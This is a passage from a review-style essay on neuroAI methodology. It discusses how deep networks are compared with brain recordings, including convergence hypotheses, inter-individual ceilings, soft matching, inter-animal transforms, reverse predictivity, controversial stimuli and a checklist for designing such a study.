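A more optimistic explanation is that the networks match the brain about equally well because they and the brain have all found the same solution. Huh, Cheung and colleagues set out the best-known version, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, in 2024. It holds that as a network has to do more tasks, fewer representations can serve them all, so capable networks should come to represent the world in the same way. A similar idea in neuroscience, the *contravariance principle*, holds that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions. *Contravariance Theory* formulates this principle mathematically for networks that solve hard tasks in a minimal way.

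Chen and Bonner's results fit this hypothesis, since the dimensions that networks share are also the ones that match the brain. The hypothesis also fits the success of networks trained by a local learning rule, which reached a similar result in a different way.

However, networks may agree because they were trained on similar images. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* tested this on four networks with the same architecture and objective. One was trained only on faces, one only on scenes, and two on sets of object photographs. All four shared less with other networks than the average network did, and those trained on a broader range of images shared slightly more. The differences were small, and the sets of images also differed in size, so this is weak evidence that training on a broader range of images makes networks converge.

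Convergence also predicts that networks better at their tasks will match the brain more closely. This was true for years, but Höfling and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Linsley, Feng and Serre reporting that the trend has broken down. Höfling and colleagues suggest that the earlier gains came from general features of natural images, which both brains and networks need, and that current networks improve at their tasks by methods the brain may not use.

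Ordinary CKA can also exaggerate convergence. With few stimuli it is biased upward, and the bias grows with effective dimensionality, so networks with higher-dimensional activity can seem to converge even if they represent different features.

The results above suggest a limited convergence, in which networks and brains share some prominent features of natural images but may compute quite different things from them. If the tied networks had all found the brain's own solution, they should also reproduce each region's similarity to the rest of visual cortex, but they differ from one another in this and all fall short. Full convergence also makes it hard to explain why some trained networks were no more accurate than networks with random weights, which have not learned a solution.

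### When other people set the ceiling

Equal scores among the best networks would be less worrying if those networks already explained everything about the brain data that they could be expected to explain. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for judging this, which a network passes if its activity is as similar to a person's brain activity as another person's brain activity is. This standard allows for real differences between people, since it would be unfair to expect a network to match one person better than other people do.

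Lampinen and colleagues distrust ceilings based on other people. We can see why if we treat the two XOR networks described earlier as two people's brains. The networks reach the same answer through different intermediate steps.

Neither contains any noise, so repeated measurements of one person would give a ceiling of 100%. But a linear regression from either person to the other explains only one third of the variance, because each discards a distinction that the other makes. A model with a single unit that gives the value of XOR also explains one third of the variance in each person, so it passes the test by predicting each person exactly as well as the other person does. Yet it accounts for none of the intermediate steps, which produce the other two thirds of the variance in both.

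A linear mapping can fix a mismatch between two people's voxels, but it can't fix this problem, because the other person's activity doesn't contain the missing distinctions.

Something similar may happen with language. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tuckute and colleagues, which found that people share a few dimensions of their response to language. Most of the explainable variance within one person lies outside these dimensions. A language model could therefore reach the between-person ceiling by capturing only the shared dimensions. We don't know how much of the remaining variance belongs to the computation, since some of it could reflect reliable differences that don't affect understanding.

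The problem is probably smaller in early visual cortex, where other people's brains covered most of the reliable directions that Nakamura and colleagues found. However, their method could have missed weaker directions that differ between people.

Using the average of several people as the reference does not solve this problem. Höfling and colleagues suggest that the average may be a better target because it is less noisy, but averaging also weakens any feature that people encode in incompatible ways. If half of the people in the XOR example had one kind of network and half had the other, the average would be a mixed code that no single person uses.

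## How can a comparison be made more informative?

Comparing a network with several brain regions, or checking which response dimensions it predicts, can distinguish networks whose overall scores are nearly equal. Researchers can also change the mapping between network and brain, the direction of prediction, the stimuli or the activity itself.

### Matching single units

Linear regression can use the same network unit to predict any number of neurons. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) points out that one unit could in principle explain thousands of cells with broadly similar preferences. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021) avoided this by pairing each network unit with a different neuron. But strict pairing leaves some units unpaired when the two systems differ in size.

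Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, let units share partners. If one system has N units and the other has M, each unit in the first distributes a weight of 1/N among the units of the second, and each unit in the second receives a total of 1/M. The score is the sum of each weight times the correlation between the two units it connects, using the weights that maximize this sum.

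Suppose one system has a colour unit and a shape unit, and another has two identical colour units and one shape unit. Units for the same feature correlate perfectly, and units for different features don't correlate at all. The first system's shape unit has a weight of 1/2 to distribute, but the second system's shape unit can receive only 1/3, so the remaining 1/6 goes to a colour unit and adds nothing to the score, which is 5/6, or 0.83. The score therefore depends on how many units each system has for each feature. It also depends on how each system spreads its features across units. If the first system is rotated by 45 degrees, both of its units mix colour and shape, and its match with the unrotated version is only 0.71, although CKA would still be 1.

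Soft matching gives a score of 0.5 when a system with only colour units, or one with only shape units, is compared with a system that has both kinds. A simpler method that matches each unit with its most similar partner would give both comparisons a perfect score, even though the colour and shape systems have nothing in common.

Khosla and Williams tested whether separately trained image networks develop similar units or only similar geometry. They rotated one network's activity and compared it with another's. The similarity score fell as the rotation increased, even when the networks had different architectures or training images. The networks' original units therefore matched better than arbitrary mixtures of them. One likely reason is that the activation function acts on each unit separately.

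They also compared four object-recognition networks with fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs. Linear regression barely distinguished the networks or the three high-level visual pathways. With soft matching, convolutional networks matched the pathway associated with object recognition better than transformers did, and all four networks matched that pathway better than the other two. Many neuroscientists would expect this, but nobody knows the true ranking, so the result can't show that soft matching ranks networks correctly. Matching a voxel with a network unit also reveals little about single cells.

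Soft matching relies on correlations between units, so the doubts of Lampinen and colleagues about such measures apply to it too.

### Using the mapping that animals need

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes using real brains to decide how flexible the mapping between a network and a brain should be. It defines the *inter-animal transform class* as the strictest set of functions that can map one animal's responses to another's as accurately as possible. Researchers would then use the same set of functions to map the network's responses to each animal's, and each animal's responses to the network's.

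Nobody knows this set in advance, so the team tested several candidate methods. A good method should accurately predict the same brain area in another animal. It should also have high *specificity*, which they measured for each area as

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the area's average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals, and b is its average dissimilarity to different areas. The result is close to 1 when the same area looks alike across animals and different areas look different.

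The first tests used simulated animals, which were copies of a network trained from different random starting weights. Linear regression predicted one copy's responses from another's only moderately well in the middle layers, but it did well on the units' summed inputs, before the activation function was applied. The activation function was softplus, log(1 + eˣ), which is close to zero for large negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones.

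For example, suppose a unit in one copy has summed inputs of −2, −1, 1 and 2 for four stimuli, and a unit in another copy has the opposite inputs, 2, 1, −1 and −2. The inputs are perfectly linearly related. After softplus, the first unit's responses are 0.13, 0.31, 1.31 and 2.13, and the second unit's are the same numbers in reverse order. A linear regression from one unit's responses to the other's explains only 85% of the variance. Undoing softplus, reversing the sign and applying softplus again predicts the other unit's responses perfectly.

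Thobani and colleagues call this three-step mapping *zippering*. In the simulated animals, it predicted responses better than linear regression and nearly as well as a flexible seven-layer network trained on a million activity patterns. It also had higher specificity than either method. In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version again predicted responses better than linear regression. In human fMRI data, zippering did no better than ridge regression, perhaps because a voxel averages over so many neurons that the effect of the activation function disappears.

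Soft matching was the least accurate predictor in the simulated animals and the mice, and it had lower specificity than ridge regression in all three populations. If a method is so strict that two animals' V1s look different, it cannot clearly separate V1 from other areas.

This is good evidence that stricter methods are not always more discriminating. But the team tested only a few kinds of mapping, and their simulated animals differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Distinguishing brain areas is also a different problem from deciding whether a network computes the way a brain does.

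### Predicting the network from the brain

Regression from a network to a brain doesn't penalise the network for features the brain lacks. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, therefore also predicted network units from macaque IT activity. Networks that explained about half the variance in IT often had units that IT could not predict. They called these units "unique" and the predictable ones "common", and found that the common units were relevant to behaviour. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* reports a related result that, among 162 networks, those with more dimensions that recur in other networks predicted macaque IT more accurately, with a correlation of 0.74.

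Thobani and colleagues found that using regression to predict networks from brains, as well as brains from networks, can separate networks that otherwise score about the same. They studied topographic networks, which arrange their units on a simulated sheet and learn under a spatial constraint. These networks predicted human visual cortex about as well as networks without the constraint did, but when cortex was used to predict the networks, some of the topographic ones scored much higher than those without the constraint. Two-way ridge regression also separated the four networks in Khosla and Williams's comparison more clearly than soft matching did.

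However, a low reverse score may simply mean that the experimenter recorded too few neurons. Suppose a network and a brain region are identical, each with 100 units carrying 100 independent features of equal variance. If the experimenter records 20 of the region's neurons, the network predicts them perfectly, but they explain only 20% of the network's variance. Muzellec and Kar found that neurons from different monkeys predict each other about equally well in both directions, so regression does not inherently favour one direction. This does not rule out the possibility that too few neurons were recorded, because two similar samples should predict each other equally well even if both are too small to predict the whole network.

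A network can also get a higher reverse score by varying along fewer dimensions. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained an image network with an added penalty that controlled how steeply its eigenvalues fell. Steeper spectra raised the share of its variance that IT could predict from 12% to 29%, but effective dimensionality fell. Their combined score is

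2FR / (F + R)

where F is the forward score, from network to brain, and R is the reverse score. It rose from about 20% to 31%. Kostousov and colleagues call the loss in forward prediction modest, but the formula implies that it fell from roughly 60% to 33%. The higher combined score may therefore partly reflect a network with fewer independent signals to predict. They tested only one layer of one type of network, so other networks may behave differently.

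The same problem could affect the topographic networks if their spatial constraint made units respond more alike. Researchers should therefore report both directions separately, along with each network's effective dimensionality and the number of recorded neurons.

### Another brain as the standard

The NeuroAI Turing Test of Feather and colleagues leaves the choice of measure to the researcher, whereas the inter-animal transform class prescribes a mapping. The researcher computes the distances between all pairs of animals and the distances between the network and each animal, then compares the two sets with a statistical test. The network passes if the test finds no significant difference and its distances to the animals are not systematically larger than their distances to one another. A complete model must also match the animals' behaviour to this standard.

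Feather and colleagues report that current networks reach about 90% of the similarity between animals on common macaque IT and mouse visual cortex datasets. The networks fall far short in a frontal area of the macaque brain and clearly short in human auditory cortex. Feather and colleagues conclude that vision researchers need harder datasets more than small improvements on existing ones.

Using other brains as the reference also affects how we interpret a confound. Malhotra and Bowers criticised IT prediction scores because image backgrounds contribute to them. Feather and colleagues reply that IT encodes more than an object's category, so some influence of the background is not necessarily a flaw in the network. A fair comparison would measure how much the backgrounds help one monkey's IT to predict another's.

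With few animals, the statistical part of the test has little power. Three animals give three distances between animals and three between the network and the animals. Even if all three network distances are larger than all three animal distances, a two-sided rank-sum test gives p = 0.10. At the usual 0.05 threshold, no network could fail this part of the test, so the result would depend entirely on the comparison of averages.

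Noisy or limited data also make the standard easier to meet, because they reduce the measured similarity between animals. Feather and colleagues recommend measuring how that similarity changes with more neurons, stimuli and repetitions. If it is still rising, the dataset is too small to show how alike the animals are.

### Combining several measures

Different measures preserve different properties, so a combination might be more informative than any one of them. In *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) combined RSA, CKA, soft matching, Procrustes distance and linear predictivity. For each measure, they built a network of links between brain regions from different people, with stronger links for more similar regions. They then repeatedly adjusted each measure's links using those of the other measures, giving weight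 to each region's five nearest neighbours. After 20 rounds, they averaged the results.

The combined measure separated brain regions with an average d′ of 21.45, nearly five times that of the best single measure. d′ ordinarily means the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread around them. Averaging the original scores gave no such improvement. The combined measure was also best at sorting 35 image networks into six families by architecture and training method.

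Among the single measures, RSA and soft matching separated brain regions better than linear predictivity did. Thobani and colleagues found that regression separated them better than soft matching, although both teams used responses to 1,000 images from the same fMRI dataset. The results may differ because the teams measured separation differently, as the invented similarities below illustrate.

| Method | Same area | Different areas | Spread | d′ | Specificity |
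|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.13 |
| Flexible | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.33 |

The strict method has a higher d′ because its scores are consistent. The flexible method has a higher specificity by Thobani and colleagues' measure, which uses dissimilarities (here, 1 minus the similarity) and increases with similarity within an area.

Some of the improvement in d′ may come from the combination procedure, because strengthening links between neighbours tends to make each group more compact. The procedure is useful for grouping systems, but it can't recover a small signal that all five measures miss.

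### Images on which models disagree

Changing the stimuli can help more than changing the measure. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) explain that accurate models necessarily agree on most ordinary test images. If two models each classify 98% of images correctly, they can disagree on at most 4%. The researchers therefore looked for images that the models classify differently.

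Suppose two models seem equally likely to be right. For an ordinary picture of a 3, one gives a 99% probability that a person will answer "3", and the other gives 98%. If the person answers "3", the first model's probability of being right rises only from 50% to 50.3%. For an image designed to make the models disagree, the first model gives "3" a probability of 90% and the second gives it 10%. The same answer then raises the first model's probability of being right from 50% to 90%.

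Kriegeskorte describes the experiments in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*. For every pair of models and every pair of digits, the team made images that one model confidently classified as one digit and the other model as the other, then asked people what they saw. Models that only learned to tell digits apart could not explain people's answers. The results favoured models that also represent how images of each digit can vary.

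Similarity comparisons can use the same method. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) designed sets of faces for which competing networks predicted different distances, then compared the predictions with people's judgements of how dissimilar the faces were. According to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), a recent review connects this work to Bayesian optimal experimental design, which selects the experiment expected to be most informative.

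Both models can still be wrong. An image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7 may not look like a digit to people. Kriegeskorte reports that all the current models usually turn out to be wrong, though some are closer than others. The result also applies only to the models compared, because images that distinguish two networks may not distinguish either from a third.

Researchers can test a single network with *model metamers*, which are different images that produce nearly the same response in a chosen layer. To make one, a researcher can start with random noise and adjust it until the layer responds as it does to a particular photograph. If people can't recognise the result, the layer is insensitive to differences that matter to human vision. For example, a unit that adds the brightness of two pixels responds identically to the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2), although a person might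 see that only the second pair is uniform.

An ordinary similarity score can miss this problem if the test photographs never vary in the property that the layer ignores. Feather and colleagues cite their 2023 work on metamers among the evidence that networks still fall short of human behaviour. They also report that networks are more likely to share invariances with people if they share them with other networks. Metamers show that a network's invariances differ from ours, but researchers still have to work out which image property is responsible.

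### Changing the activity

Even with well-chosen images, comparing activity can't show whether a system uses the information in that activity. *Representation with a capital 'R'* recommends explicit models of how later stages read out the information. These models can predict how behaviour should change when an experimenter alters the activity.

Networks can help experimenters control neurons. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023) describes an experiment in which Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images that made macaque V4 sites fire 39% above the highest rate seen for natural images. This tests a network's predictions much more strictly than held-out photographs do. But because the experiment changed the image rather than V4's activity alone, it doesn't show what the rest of the brain does with V4's signals.

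Removing units from a network and fitting a new regression from the remaining ones tests whether the removed units are needed to predict brain responses, not whether the network needs them for its own task. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026) used this method on units that respond selectively to categories, to predict responses in brain regions with similar preferences. The researchers concluded that the selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting these responses. This shows that the other units contain enough information for the regression.

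A more direct test is to change the activity and observe the system's output. Lampinen and colleagues agree that this gives stronger evidence, but object that researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to change. In their network with easy and hard features, a researcher might find the easy feature with PCA, alter it and see one of the network's answers change. This would correctly show that the easy feature matters, but the researcher might never look for the hard one.

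Strong interventions can also hide other causes. Suppose a network reports a face if either of two units responds above 5. Setting the first unit to 100 produces the answer "face" whatever the second unit does, so a researcher might conclude that only the first unit is responsible, although the second can produce the same answer. If both units are above 5, switching off the first doesn't change the answer, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the first unit plays no role.

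Lampinen and colleagues therefore call for researchers to characterise behaviour completely and find the signals responsible for each part of it. In the network with two features, a researcher who listed the outputs would see that the easy feature explains only one of them, and would know to keep looking. Listing everything an animal does is much harder. A practical approach is to test a wide range of tasks and conditions, including behaviour that the largest signals do not explain.

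### A checklist for one study

Suppose a team wants to know whether macaque IT represents objects more like network A, which emphasises shape, or network B, which emphasises texture. The networks have the same architecture but were trained on different images.

1. *Define the aim.* The question is how strongly IT represents shape relative to texture. Finding that IT represents both would not answer it.

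2. *Choose images that separate the models.* In ordinary photographs, cat shapes nearly always have cat fur. The team instead combines 20 shapes with 15 textures to make 300 images, and checks that A and B predict different distances between them.

3. *Choose a measure with suitable invariances.* RSA with crossnobis distances ignores rotations, which is acceptable because the team isn't asking which neurons carry each feature. It responds to the relative strength of shape and texture, as the question requires. Regression without a penalty would be a poor main measure because it can rescale the two features. Regression in both directions can still help to show whether a network lacks features or has extra ones.

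4. *Set up controls.* The team changes the image order between recording sessions and cross-validates distances across them. It also scores untrained copies of both networks, a simple model based on size and brightness, and another monkey's IT. For regression, it divides the shapes into four groups and the textures into three. Each of the 12 tests uses 25 images with both new shapes and new textures, so every image serves as a test image once.

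5. *Run a recovery test.* Before recording, the team replaces IT with a separately trained copy of A, samples as many units as it expects to record neurons, and adds realistic noise. It runs the full analysis many times, then does the same with a copy of B. If the right network wins less than, say, 95% of the time, the team adds images or repetitions. It also simulates a system that represents shape and texture equally, to see how often the analysis wrongly favours A or B.

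6. *Decide what each result would support.* If A wins by a margin that the simulations rarely produce by chance, the team can claim that the balance of shape and texture in the recorded neurons is closer to A's than to B's for objects like these. It can't claim that IT computes shape in the same way as A, or that the monkey uses these signals. To test their use, the team could train monkeys to report shape on some trials and texture on others, then alter the activity related to each feature and measure both kinds of report. It should test texture even if it explains little of the variance.
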